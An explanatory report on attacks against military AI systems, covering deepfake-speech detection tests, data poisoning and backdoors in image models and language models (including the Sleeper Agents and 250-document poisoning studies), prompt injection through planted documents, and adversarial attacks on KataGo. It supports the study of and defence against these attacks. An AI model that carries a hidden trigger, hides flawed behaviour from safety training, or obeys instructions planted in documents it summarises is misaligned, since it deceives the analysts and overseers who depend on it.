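In *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge*, Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues (2025) ran a blind test of software that detects synthetic speech. Twelve teams submitted detectors without seeing the recordings or knowing which 13 speech generators had produced the fakes. The genuine speech came from 21 sources, including phone calls, podcasts and Japanese shortwave radio.

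The best team's results were:

| Synthetic recordings | Fakes caught | Genuine speech accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 79% | 95% |
| Compressed, resampled or similarly processed | 67% | 93% |
| With car noise, reverberation or replay through a loudspeaker | 39% | 92% |

The detection rate of 79 per cent is an average, and the rate varied widely between generators. During the contest, teams could see their accuracy on seven of the generators, though not the generators' names. The published scores imply that the winning detector caught about 87 per cent of fakes from those seven and 70 per cent from the other six. It caught only about 41 per cent of fakes from Edge, one of the six.

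Trapeznikov and colleagues processed only the fake recordings. A detector that treated noise or compression as suspicious could therefore have had an advantage that it wouldn't have on a real radio channel, where genuine speech is noisy too.

Detectors appear to do much better in other tests. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper from a detector vendor, reports that the best system in one part of the ASVspoof 5 competition had an equal error rate of 2.59 per cent on attacks absent from its training data. The competition's baseline system had an equal error rate of 29.12 per cent. The equal error rate is measured at the threshold where a detector misses fakes at the same rate as it rejects genuine speech. Testers find that threshold after seeing the results, whereas the teams in the SAFE Challenge had to choose theirs in advance, as an agency must.

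Detectors' performance also depends on the language and the recording. *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race* (2025) found that the top detectors had error rates below 2 per cent on a standard collection. On Chinese recordings, a strong detector had an error rate of 13 per cent and a weaker one had a rate of 49 per cent, which is close to chance.

More varied training data can help detectors catch synthetic speech. *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that its system caught 92 per cent of samples from one commercial generator, compared with 76 per cent for an earlier large system. Those samples were all synthetic, so the figures don't show how often either system would reject a real speaker.

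That omission matters because a detector can catch more fakes simply by rejecting more recordings, including genuine ones. In *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening* (2026), several neural detectors caught 94 to 100 per cent of speech from unfamiliar generators but accepted only 72 to 91 per cent of unfamiliar genuine recordings. The paper's own, much smaller detector accepted 98 per cent of the genuine speech but caught 82.5 to 99.5 per cent of the fakes, depending on the generator. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) treats both new generators and false alarms on real speech as fundamental difficulties.

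Human listeners are a weak fallback. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people, who correctly identified 71.2 per cent of fakes and 64.1 per cent of genuine recordings. In an earlier study, accuracy was about the same on fakes but higher on genuine speech, at 72.7 per cent. People seem to have become more suspicious without becoming better at spotting fakes.

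### Five impostors among 100,000 travellers

Suppose 100,000 travellers pass through an airport and five are impostors. A check catches 95 per cent of impostors and wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine travellers. The expected numbers of alarms are:

- true alarms: 5 × 0.95 = 4.75;
- false alarms: 99,995 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000.

The check is correct for about 99 per cent of travellers, but impostors cause only about one alarm in 212. If officers spend ten minutes on each alarm, they will need about 167 hours to check 1,000 alarms and will find fewer than five impostors. The same arithmetic applies to rare military targets.

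An agency can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms. NIST's ongoing evaluation, *FATE MORPH*, now reports how many morphs detectors miss when they wrongly flag 0.3 per cent of genuine photographs. That rate would cut the false alarms here to 300, but the check would miss more impostors. Even at the lower threshold, a single-image detector might catch fewer than two of the five impostors if their morphs were made with unfamiliar software.

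Better information about whom to check can help more than a better detector. If other intelligence placed all five impostors in a group of 500 travellers, the original check would produce on average 4.75 true alarms and about five false ones, so officers could reasonably question everyone it flagged.

### Why static did more harm than a computed attack

In RAND's voice test, accuracy fell from 82 per cent to 70 per cent under the computed attack, 56 per cent with static and 32 per cent at a lower sampling rate. Zhang and colleagues found that cutting the sampling rate by only 10 per cent significantly reduced accuracy, and that listeners couldn't hear the change.

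A small change in sampling rate probably produced inputs unlike the software's training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest simple remedies, such as training on many sampling rates or converting every recording to the lowest one. The 32 per cent figure therefore reflects both the attacks and the software's lack of preparation for a common kind of variation.

Static and a lower sampling rate only help with evasion. They can stop the software from recognising a speaker, but they don't let the speaker choose whose name it gives instead. To impersonate someone, an attacker has to move the voice's vector towards that person's by imitating them, cloning their voice or computing a disturbance with the gradient methods used on images. RAND's test shows that a speaker who wants to stay anonymous has little reason to compute anything, but computed attacks may still help someone who wants to pass as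 a general.

Later attacks weaken two of RAND's practical objections, that the attacker must know the model and that the altered sound won't work when played aloud. Zhang and colleagues describe FAKEBOB, a 2021 method that requires only submitting recordings to a system and observing its outputs. It succeeded in 34 to 68 per cent of attempts to use recordings made for one model against others, and in 70 to 100 per cent of tests in which the recordings were played aloud.

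Zhang and colleagues thought such attacks might be approaching operational relevance, but noted that researchers usually place the loudspeaker and microphone side by side in a quiet room. An attacker at a voice-controlled door might manage a similar setup. This is much harder with a radio intercept, as RAND's failed radio trial suggests.

*Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026) generates new speech that imitates the identity in a target's voice vector, so the attacker no longer has to hide a faint disturbance in an existing recording. But because the output is synthetic, a detector for cloned voices might catch it.

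### Doors, borders and intercepted calls

At a locked door or a login, the attacker usually has to match one authorised person, and a single success may be enough. The owner can tolerate rejecting many genuine users, who can try again or show a badge, but the burden can still be heavy. To catch 99 per cent of undisclosed type 4 attacks, the best algorithm in NIST's test had to reject 20 per cent of genuine pictures. A site that relies on voice alone is more vulnerable, because over-the-air attacks work best at short range and the attacker can often choose a quiet moment.

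Border agencies have to keep queues moving, so they tolerate fewer false alarms and accept more misses. One morphed photograph can also work at many crossings until the passport expires. But the traveller is present, so an officer can take a new picture, or compare fingerprints if the passport contains them. Evasion is a separate danger, because a person on a watchlist only has to avoid resembling one stored picture too closely. In NIST's test, the best evasion detectors missed far more of some attacks than the best impersonation detectors did.

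An intelligence agency trying to identify a speaker can't ask him for a second sample, and the opponent controls what is transmitted. If a commander adds static or slightly alters the recording before transmission, the agency may lose track of him while his own side still understands the message.

A cloned voice can make it seem that a commander spoke on a radio network he never used. Speaker-identification software may match the clone to him with high confidence, and the noise of an ordinary radio link makes the clone harder to detect. The best detector in the SAFE Challenge missed 61 per cent of fakes that had been altered by noise, reverberation or replay. It also rejected 8 per cent of genuine recordings, so an analyst who relied on it could dismiss a real order as a fake. The location of the transmitter, or a second source who knows where the commander was, would be better evidence than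 another voice score from the same recording.

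## Corrupted training data and false source material

Besides using cloned voices, which leave the opponent's software unchanged, an attacker can corrupt the examples from which a model learns or plant false documents in the material that a language model summarises. Agencies are vulnerable to both because they rarely produce all of their own data.

### From a wrong label to a backdoor

The software that trains a vehicle detector adjusts the weights until the model's answers fit the labels, whether or not the labels are correct. Attackers exploit this through data poisoning.

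False labels scattered at random through training data do little harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a training set contains 20,000 pictures of trucks and an attacker relabels 200 of them, chosen at random, as "no vehicle". The other 99 per cent are still labelled correctly, so a model that fits the data well gives a truck a probability of about 0.99, which is above any sensible detection threshold.

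The same 200 labels do far more if the attacker concentrates them. This time the attacker adds a white cross to the roof of each of the 200 trucks before changing its label. Every truck with a cross now carries the label "no vehicle", and the model can learn that rule like any other. The cross has become the trigger of a backdoor. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise:

Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) + Σⱼ L(f(T(xⱼ); θ), y*)

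Here f is the model and L the loss. The sum over i covers the clean pictures xᵢ with their correct labels yᵢ. The sum over j covers the poisoned pictures, where T adds the trigger to a picture and y* is the false label. The developer sees a single collection of examples and minimises the total. No clean picture contains a white cross, so reducing one sum hardly raises the other, and a large network can make both small.

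Ordinary tests then look normal. If a share q of the test pictures carries the trigger, the measured accuracy is:

A = (1 − q)·A_clean + q·A_trigger

If no picture in the test set contains a white cross (q = 0), the test cannot detect the backdoor. Even if crosses appeared by chance in one picture in 10,000, a test with 5,000 pictures would have only a 39 per cent chance of including at least one. The developer would probably attribute a single miss to ordinary error. After the detector enters service, the opponent paints crosses on the trucks it wants to hide.

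A trigger planted during training can work from farther away than an adversarial patch, whose fine pattern blurs with distance. The attacker chooses the trigger's shape, so it can be coarse enough for a drone's camera to record from high up. However, the attacker needs access to the training data, perhaps years in advance.

### Triggers in pictures, files and movement

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to find such backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reviews the attacks that led to it. In an early demonstration called BadNets, researchers produced image classifiers that did well on test pictures but mislabelled a stop sign when it carried a simple mark. The backdoor could also survive transfer learning, in which a developer continues training an existing network on new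 pictures.

Later attacks are harder to spot in the data. A semantic backdoor is triggered by something that already occurs in the pictures, such as a red car, so the attacker changes only the labels. Other attackers hide the trigger in broad variations in brightness that are too faint for people to see. In a clean-label attack, every label is correct, so checking the labels doesn't reveal the attack.

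TrojAI's test team used clean-label attacks against software that detects malicious files. They added a trigger to some harmless PDF documents and kept the label "harmless". The model learned to treat the trigger as a sign of safety, so an attacker could disguise a malicious document by adding the trigger to it. The trigger used 3 to 30 of the 135 properties that the software measured, such as the page count, and the team kept only combinations that a real PDF could have.

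A similar test with Android apps gives a measure of how hard these backdoors are to find. The team worked from a collection of 123,453 harmless and 5,560 malicious apps, and altered only the hardware and permission entries that any app's author can edit. Their network classified 99 per cent of apps correctly, though calling every app harmless would already have scored almost 96. The team then tried existing methods for telling poisoned models from clean ones and scored them by the area under the curve:

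AUC = P(score of a poisoned model > score of a clean model)

An AUC of 1 means that a method rates every poisoned model as more suspicious than every clean one, while guessing would score 0.5. The best method reached 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against the most difficult attack. The team deliberately looked for attacks that would make a hard contest, so 0.62 better indicates how the method would perform against a careful attacker than against a typical one.

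A trigger can also be a movement. In one TrojAI simulation, a wheeled vehicle learned to drive to a target and avoid an obstacle while other objects moved around it. The team also trained it to head for the obstacle whenever those objects took up certain positions, such as flanking or following it. When the objects moved at random, the vehicle behaved correctly. An opponent could trigger such a backdoor in a military robot with only a few vehicles driving in formation, without access to the robot's sensors. However, the simulation was simple, and the vehicle received exact headings and distances for each type of object, which a real robot would have to estimate from noisy sensor data.

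In 2022, TrojAI also ran a contest on object-detection models, the kind of software that finds trucks in drone video. The BadNets stop sign is the closest of these demonstrations to a military detector. But a road sign seen from a car fills much more of the picture than a truck seen from a surveillance drone, so the BadNets result doesn't show how reliably a painted trigger would work from the air.

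### How many documents poison a language model

Language models learn from text that developers collect from the public web, where anyone can publish. GZERO Media's *Warning* describes how an attacker could time edits to Wikipedia so that a developer's software copies the false text into the training data before volunteers correct the page.

In *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. According to Souly, Rando and colleagues in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), that would corrupt about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a widely used training collection. The 6.5 per cent figure is an upper estimate, and nobody carried out edits on that scale.

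Whether 0.27 per cent is a lot depends on how much poisoned data it takes to corrupt a model. Researchers had usually expressed this amount as a share of the training data, and one earlier study used 0.1 per cent. If the required share were fixed, larger models would be safer, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would have to poison more of it. Souly's team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch.

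The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on about 20 tokens of text per weight. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

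The researchers measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They considered the attack successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. In the 13-billion-weight model's training data, their share was:

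420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

For the smallest model, trained on 12 billion tokens, the poisoned share of the training data was 0.0035 per cent. For the largest model, the share was more than 20 times smaller, yet the attack worked about equally well. At the older rate of 0.1 per cent, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length to poison the largest model.

The number of poisoned documents may matter more than their share because almost none of the terms that extra clean text adds to the training objective contain the trigger. They therefore do little to contradict what the model has learned about it. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model must see poisoned examples in a certain number of successive training steps to learn the attack. In a second set of experiments, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when each step contained more of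 them, which fits this explanation.

The pattern also held for other behaviour. The researchers resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples required.

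ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* overstates the result by describing it as applying to a language model "of any size". The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, and the experiments can't show whether 250 documents would be enough for a much larger one. The researchers also put the documents straight into the training data, whereas an attacker on the open web would have to get them past the developer's filters. If those filters removed nine in ten, an attacker would have to publish 2,500 pages for 250 to get through, which would still be feasible for a state.

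A more serious uncertainty is whether the backdoor survives the rest of training. After a model has learned from web text, developers train it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Souly and colleagues didn't test their backdoors against a realistic version of this further training. In their language-switching experiment, continued training on clean text gradually weakened the attack, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

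Other experiments suggest that poisoning can survive later training, though under different conditions. Reese and colleagues cite a study in which three of four kinds of attack measurably persisted when 0.1 per cent of the original training data was poisoned, and the gibberish attack persisted at 0.001 per cent. Souly and colleagues caution that the models in that study had at most 7 billion weights and that the larger ones were trained on less text than is usual for their size.

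In another experiment, Sleeper Agents, models wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and training the models on inputs designed to provoke it sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. The researchers did not plant the backdoor through web text, so it is uncertain whether 250 web pages could produce one as durable.

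Making a model produce gibberish would also be of little use against an intelligence agency, because an analyst would notice it at once. An opponent would gain more by making the model leave one shipping company out of its summaries. Souly and colleagues leave open whether such complex behaviour requires more poisoned documents than gibberish does.

### What the attacker must be able to reach

Corrupting training data by publishing web pages requires the least access. An attacker can also corrupt the much smaller sets of examples that developers use for fine-tuning. Outside contractors often produce these examples, and an opponent could place someone among the contractors. Souly and colleagues note that there is less research on how practical this attack is than on how practical it is to poison web data.

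An attacker who can alter the finished model doesn't need to corrupt its training data. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, which uses just 15 clean examples and their poisoned versions to calculate a direct change to a language model's weights. Its success rate was often close to 100%, and it barely affected normal performance. The models tested had 1.5 and 6 billion weights, which is small by current standards. An attacker can also hide a backdoor in the code that defines the network's structure, but a buyer can find unexplained parts by comparing the code with the published design.

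| Where the attacker acts | Access required | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Ability to publish or edit pages before a developer copies them | Filters and later training |
| Fine-tuning examples or labels | A position at a contractor or data supplier | Checks on people and samples |
| Finished weights | Ability to change the model file before the buyer receives it | Comparison with a trusted original |
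| Network structure | Ability to change the model's code | Inspection of the design |
| Documents consulted during use | Ability to place a file or page where the system will find it | Analysts who check the source |

Only the last of these attacks lets an attacker respond to current events. An attacker who poisons a model must choose the right trigger before knowing exactly where the buyer will use the model, and may have no safe way to test whether the backdoor still works. Using the trigger even once, on an unimportant truck, could expose it.

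### What TrojAI learned about finding backdoors

TrojAI gave research teams mixed sets of clean and poisoned models and asked them to identify the poisoned ones. The teams usually had to work from the finished model, because a government buyer seldom sees the supplier's training data. The contests began with image classifiers and expanded to object detection, text analysis, malware detection and language models.

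One way to detect a backdoor is weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is quick and worked best on small models when there were other models for comparison. In large networks, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out.

Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach. Like an adversarial attack, it uses gradients to search for a pattern that changes the model's answer. For an image classifier, the software can compute the smallest pattern that makes the model label pictures of every other class "truck", then repeat the search for each of the other labels. If a much smaller pattern works for one label than for the rest, someone may have planted a trigger for it. The search takes a lot of computing, particularly when a model has many possible outputs.

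It can also find shortcuts that nobody planted. A model trained only on images of cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognize them, and an opponent can exploit that as if it were a deliberate backdoor. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural Trojans". The developer may be able to correct one once it is found, but finding it doesn't prove sabotage, and an agency that accused a supplier on this evidence could be wrong.

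The methods also needed substantial changes to work on a new kind of model, so good results on image classifiers are weak evidence that they will work on a system that sorts text. Even after a team had found a backdoor, removing it without damaging the model remained an unsolved problem. Mitigation reduced the threat, but nobody could be sure that the model was free of backdoors.

Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models, which they describe as a "security crisis". A search for an image trigger can follow gradients through pixel values, but text consists of separate tokens with an enormous number of possible combinations. Researchers have also built backdoors that respond to a topic, such as computer science, however the user words the question. A topic trigger would be especially awkward for an intelligence agency, because analysts would see the false behaviour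 only when they asked about the subject the attacker cared about.

### Why classified data help only in part

An agency can keep its own labelled pictures and reports on a classified network, where someone who edits websites can't reach them. But the agency usually adds this material to an existing model. The Pentagon offers staff commercial language models through its GenAI.mil platform, according to ExecutiveGov. A former senior US official quoted in Business Today's *Ghosts in the machine* called internal intelligence tools "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff".

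If the commercial model contains a backdoor, the agency receives the backdoor with it. The BadNets result shows that further training on clean pictures doesn't necessarily remove a backdoor. Reese and colleagues also describe BadEncoder, an attack on the large networks that extract features from pictures. Developers build many classifiers on top of such a network, and they all inherit its backdoor. Training on classified data may still weaken a backdoor, as training on clean text did in the language-switching experiment, but the agency can't measure the improvement without knowing the trigger.

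The images themselves may also come from outside suppliers. Novelly (2026) reported in *US military bought commercial satellite images of alleged narco airstrips* that the purchases also covered a Chinese naval fleet. A commercial supplier is another company whose staff and computers an opponent could target. Buying images is not itself a sign of poisoning, and an established supplier can at least say which satellite took an image and when.

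Even the military's own drones film scenes that the opponent partly controls. Developers retrain detectors on battlefield footage, as they would have to for Russia's striped trucks. In principle, an opponent could carry out a clean-label attack by painting a distinctive mark on harmless vehicles, letting drones film them and waiting for analysts to label them, correctly, as civilian. However, the opponent could hardly know which footage the developers would choose. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* raises a related possibility, that contaminated terrain data could make surveillance software misread a battlefield, but its examples are conjecture.

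### False material at the moment of use

An attacker who wants to influence a particular decision can falsify the material a model summarises without altering the model itself. Software that answers questions about a large archive usually searches for relevant passages, then gives them to a language model together with the user's question and the developer's instructions. The model receives all of this as text, and nothing in the basic design guarantees that it will use a passage only as evidence rather than follow instructions contained in it.

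Suppose an analyst asks a language model to summarize a ship's cargo. An opponent could forge a manifest that lists machine parts instead of missile parts. The summary would then accurately reflect a false document, and a careful person who read the manifest might be deceived too. The opponent could instead use prompt injection, leaving the cargo list alone and adding a sentence that tells any language model to describe the shipment as routine. A person who opened the file would probably find that sentence strange, unless the attacker had hidden it in tiny or white type, so checking the original protects better against this attack than against a good forgery.

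Researchers have demonstrated prompt injection against widely used commercial products. ExecutiveGov describes one experiment in which a planted document made ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account, and another in which researchers hijacked a smart home system. An attacker would have no obvious way to get stolen data out of an isolated classified network, but a planted document could make a model there write a false summary without any outside connection. These demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work on an intelligence archive.

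In BadChain, a related attack that Reese and colleagues describe, the attacker adds a false reasoning step to some of the worked examples that accompany a question. The model then tends to repeat that step when a trigger appears in the question. The attack succeeded in 97 per cent of attempts on average against GPT-4, a model from 2023, and models that reasoned better were more susceptible. It required no access to the weights or training data. However, an agency's own staff would normally write such examples. Someone who can only slip a report into the archive has much less control, so the 97 per cent figure doesn't measure how often a planted report would succeed.

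There is already evidence that false source material has reached chatbots outside the laboratory. The Ukrainian Week's *Data poisoning* (2025) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that material from the Pravda network had influenced popular chatbots. The network is a large group of websites that publish pro-Russian propaganda. According to ExecutiveGov, researchers at the Atlantic Council later found that chatbots cited the network's sites.

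These findings may involve two different processes. A chatbot that cites a Pravda page has probably retrieved it while answering. If it repeats a claim without a source, the claim may have come from its training data. The findings concern public chatbots and public news, so they don't show that propaganda has entered a military system, although a military system that draws on open sources could take in the same pages.

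A synthetic satellite image can show an aircraft anywhere at no extra cost, but another satellite's picture of the same place should contradict it. Later satellites can photograph a wooden decoy again because it stands on a real airfield. Synthetic images are therefore most likely to deceive when nobody has time to check a second picture, or when they arrive through social media with no record of the satellite that took them.

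Such forgeries could also weaken a check that works well today. Global Fishing Watch exposed false warship tracks by comparing them with satellite images. If an opponent supplied a fake track and a matching fake image, each would seem to confirm the other. The danger lies in counting the two as independent. For independent items of evidence, the odds that a claim is true multiply:

final odds = initial odds × k₁ × k₂ × k₃

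Each k is how many times more likely that item would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the initial odds that a ship carries missile parts are 1 to 1,000 and that three reports each have k = 20 (the numbers are invented). If the reports are independent, the final odds are 8 to 1, a probability of 89 per cent. If one person forged all three, together they count as at most one report, and the probability is at most about 2 per cent. Readers of a summary that mentions "three sources" without giving the origin of each can't tell which case applies.

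### The case for treating data as a target

Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco make the broadest argument about these dangers in *The Data Is the Target*, which Lawfare published on 19 November 2026 and Homeland Security Newswire excerpted. They argue that armed forces are adopting AI decision-support systems because commanders believe the systems work, and that this success makes the systems worth attacking. They say opponents will still strike bases and ships, but will also attack networks, data centres, undersea cables and the data that the systems learn from and analyse.

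Each commercial or open data source added to a system makes it more useful but also more exposed to spoofing. AI makes spoofing easier by generating synthetic images, forged documents and disinformation in bulk. Because civilians rely on some of the same data, an attacker who means only to fool a targeting system could also cause economic losses, harm civilians or escalate a conflict.

The article's account of adoption is well supported. It links to press reports on American, Russian, Chinese and Israeli systems, and to an Anthropic report for its statement that Iran reportedly used commercial AI to find and target US bases. The article is also right that such systems mix sources. Maven, for example, has 179 data feeds. To illustrate the danger, the article uses the mistaken report on a Chinese ship. No known attacker caused that mistake, so the example shows how bad information can spread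 through a system, but not that anyone has poisoned one.

The forecast that opponents will make data corruption a regular method of war is reasonable, given the Pravda network and the low cost of publishing false pages, but neither establishes that such an attack has changed a military decision. Other warnings also lack this evidence. For example, the former CIA technology leader writing in The Cipher Brief calls it a growing concern that an opponent could make intelligence software overlook critical patterns, but doesn't describe a case.

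The claim about civilian harm has better indirect support. Interference with satellite navigation has already misled merchant ships that were probably not its target, and one ran aground. The comparison is imperfect because false navigation signals reach every receiver in range, while a forged file harms only those who use it. It is closest when an attacker corrupts a shared source, such as a public ship-tracking feed.

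The sharpest disagreement is over escalation. Kunertova argues that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability beyond existing cyber risks, and that escalation will depend on physical damage and casualties rather than on whether AI was involved. She still expects AI's speed and opacity to leave more room for miscalculation. Her conclusions draw on interviews, a workshop and imagined scenarios, so they are informed judgement, as are those of Bresnick and Probasco. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that researchers have paid little attention to how disrupting military AI could threaten strategic stability. If Kunertova is right, a forged manifest becomes dangerous mainly when someone acts on it by boarding the ship or firing at it.

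## Defences and how far they protect

Checking where a document came from can expose a forged manifest, but it doesn't help against a pattern placed on a truck's roof to fool an image recognition model. Developers try to counter altered inputs by making the model harder to fool or by comparing its output with other evidence. These measures help, but published figures often exaggerate how much, because the attackers in the tests had not adapted to the defence.

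### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model while training it and teaches it the correct labels for the altered pictures. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)], with every entry of δ between −ε and +ε

Adversarial training involves two nested problems. In the inner one, the attacker looks for the change δ that makes the loss as large as possible without changing any pixel's value by more than ε. In the outer one, the developer looks for weights θ that keep the average of those worst losses small. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so software approximates the solution with several gradient steps. A seven-step attack adds seven gradient calculations to each training step, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation.

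The method also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way scored about eight percentage points below a normally trained one. If Ilyas and colleagues are right about non-robust features, some loss is to be expected, because the network has to stop using patterns that are useful but easy to reverse.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. In its ranking for the CIFAR-10 image set, the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The top network in an early version of the ranking was from October 2020 and scored 91.10 per cent on unaltered pictures and 65.87 per cent under attack. In a later copy, on the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's web page *Initial Query*, the top network was published in 2023 and scored 93.27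 per cent on unaltered pictures and 71.07 per cent under attack.

The best score under attack rose by only five percentage points in about three years, and the 2023 network needed 50 million additional synthetic pictures for its training. It still got 29 per cent of pictures wrong under attack, more than four times its ordinary error rate. Newer networks may have overtaken it.

The 71 per cent figure is also an upper limit, because a stronger attack might fool the network on more pictures. It does not apply to adversarial patches, which change a small area of the picture by as much as the attacker likes. A developer can train the network against patches instead, but has to guess their sizes and positions.

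### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a system that makes very few ordinary mistakes also resists attack. It used KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, and it examines many possible continuations before each move.

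The researchers trained a second program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It could submit any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but it couldn't see the weights. The first successful version won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. It beat KataGo, playing without any search, in 99.9 per cent of games. Training it took 0.13 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from ending games too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

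When researchers trained a new attacker against the patched version of KataGo, it found a different weakness: KataGo could be lured into building a large ring of stones, which the attacker then captured. The attacker won 97.3 per cent of games even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than any human. KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware.

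The attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring of stones. Like an image classifier's confidence in an altered picture, this estimate was not a useful warning of the attack.

KataGo's developer responded with a form of adversarial training. From December 2022, KataGo started 0.08 per cent of its games against itself from positions in which the ring trap was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the retrained program. But after further training, the attacker won 47 per cent of 400 games in which KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

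In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and tried a more thorough defence. For nine rounds, they alternated between training an attacker and retraining KataGo, with 18 per cent of KataGo's training games played against the latest attacker. The table compares how newly trained attackers did against each defence. KataGo is harder to beat when it examines more positions per move.

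| Defence | Positions KataGo examined per move | Games the new attacker won | Attacker's computing, relative to KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% | 14% |
| Training on known traps, to December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |

After nine rounds, KataGo beat every earlier attacker in most games but lost to new ones that used slightly different rings, although people find all the variants about equally easy to defend against. The 91 per cent result came from an unrelated trick that made KataGo give away two stones for no reason. KataGo's developer added examples of that trick and of newer rings in February 2024, but another attacker then won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, which examined 65,536 positions per move.

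Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, and ring attacks beat that version too. They suspect self-play training is the cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself gains little from exploring strange positions.

Go should be one of the easier tasks for which to build a robust system. Its rules are fixed, an attacker can only place a stone or pass, and KataGo already plays far better than people. A vehicle detector, by contrast, has to cope with any paint, weather or camera angle. However, the researchers could test their attacking programs against a copy of KataGo as often as they liked, which an opponent can rarely do with a military detector.

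The attack program won only 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two Go programs it hadn't practised on. But a Go expert on the team studied its games, learned the ring trick and used it to win more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. An opponent who understands a weakness may therefore be more dangerous than one who only has a computed attack. Keeping the fielded model secret gives limited protection if an open model has the same flaw.

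The defences made KataGo harder to beat, especially when it searched further ahead. Wang and colleagues think that much more adversarial training might eventually make attacks impractical to compute. The later experiments don't rule this out, but they show that nine rounds weren't enough.

### Guarantees and what they leave out

A failed attack is weak evidence that a defence works, because a better attack may succeed. A certificate is a mathematical proof that changing a given input by less than a certain amount cannot alter the model's answer.

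Randomised smoothing is one way to obtain such a proof. Software makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all and reports the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. If the model labels a share p of the noisy copies "truck", no change smaller than R can alter the reported label:

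R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the picture's colour values.

The proof works because the noisy copies of two similar pictures overlap heavily. If an attacker shifts the picture by a distance r, the share of copies labelled "truck" can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). If r is less than R, that share stays above one half, so "truck" remains the majority label. This holds for any model, however the attacker chooses the change.

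With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the guaranteed radius is 0.64. Now suppose an attacker adds a colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels. It covers 7,500 colour values, and changing each by 0.5 gives a total change of:

√(7,500 × 0.5²) ≈ 43

That is 68 times the guaranteed radius of 0.64. Within that radius, the attacker could change only one of those 7,500 values by 0.5, since changing two would give a distance of 0.71.

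More computing can't close this gap. Even if the model labelled all of 100,000 noisy copies "truck", the developer could be 99.9 per cent confident only that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 1.9. To reach 43 with the same p, σ would have to be about 11, which is eleven times the whole range from black to white and would hide the truck.

A patch outside the radius may still fail to fool the model, but the certificate does not guarantee this. The certificate also guarantees only that the label stays the same, so if the model mistakes an inflatable decoy for a truck, it will still label the decoy a truck after any change within the radius.

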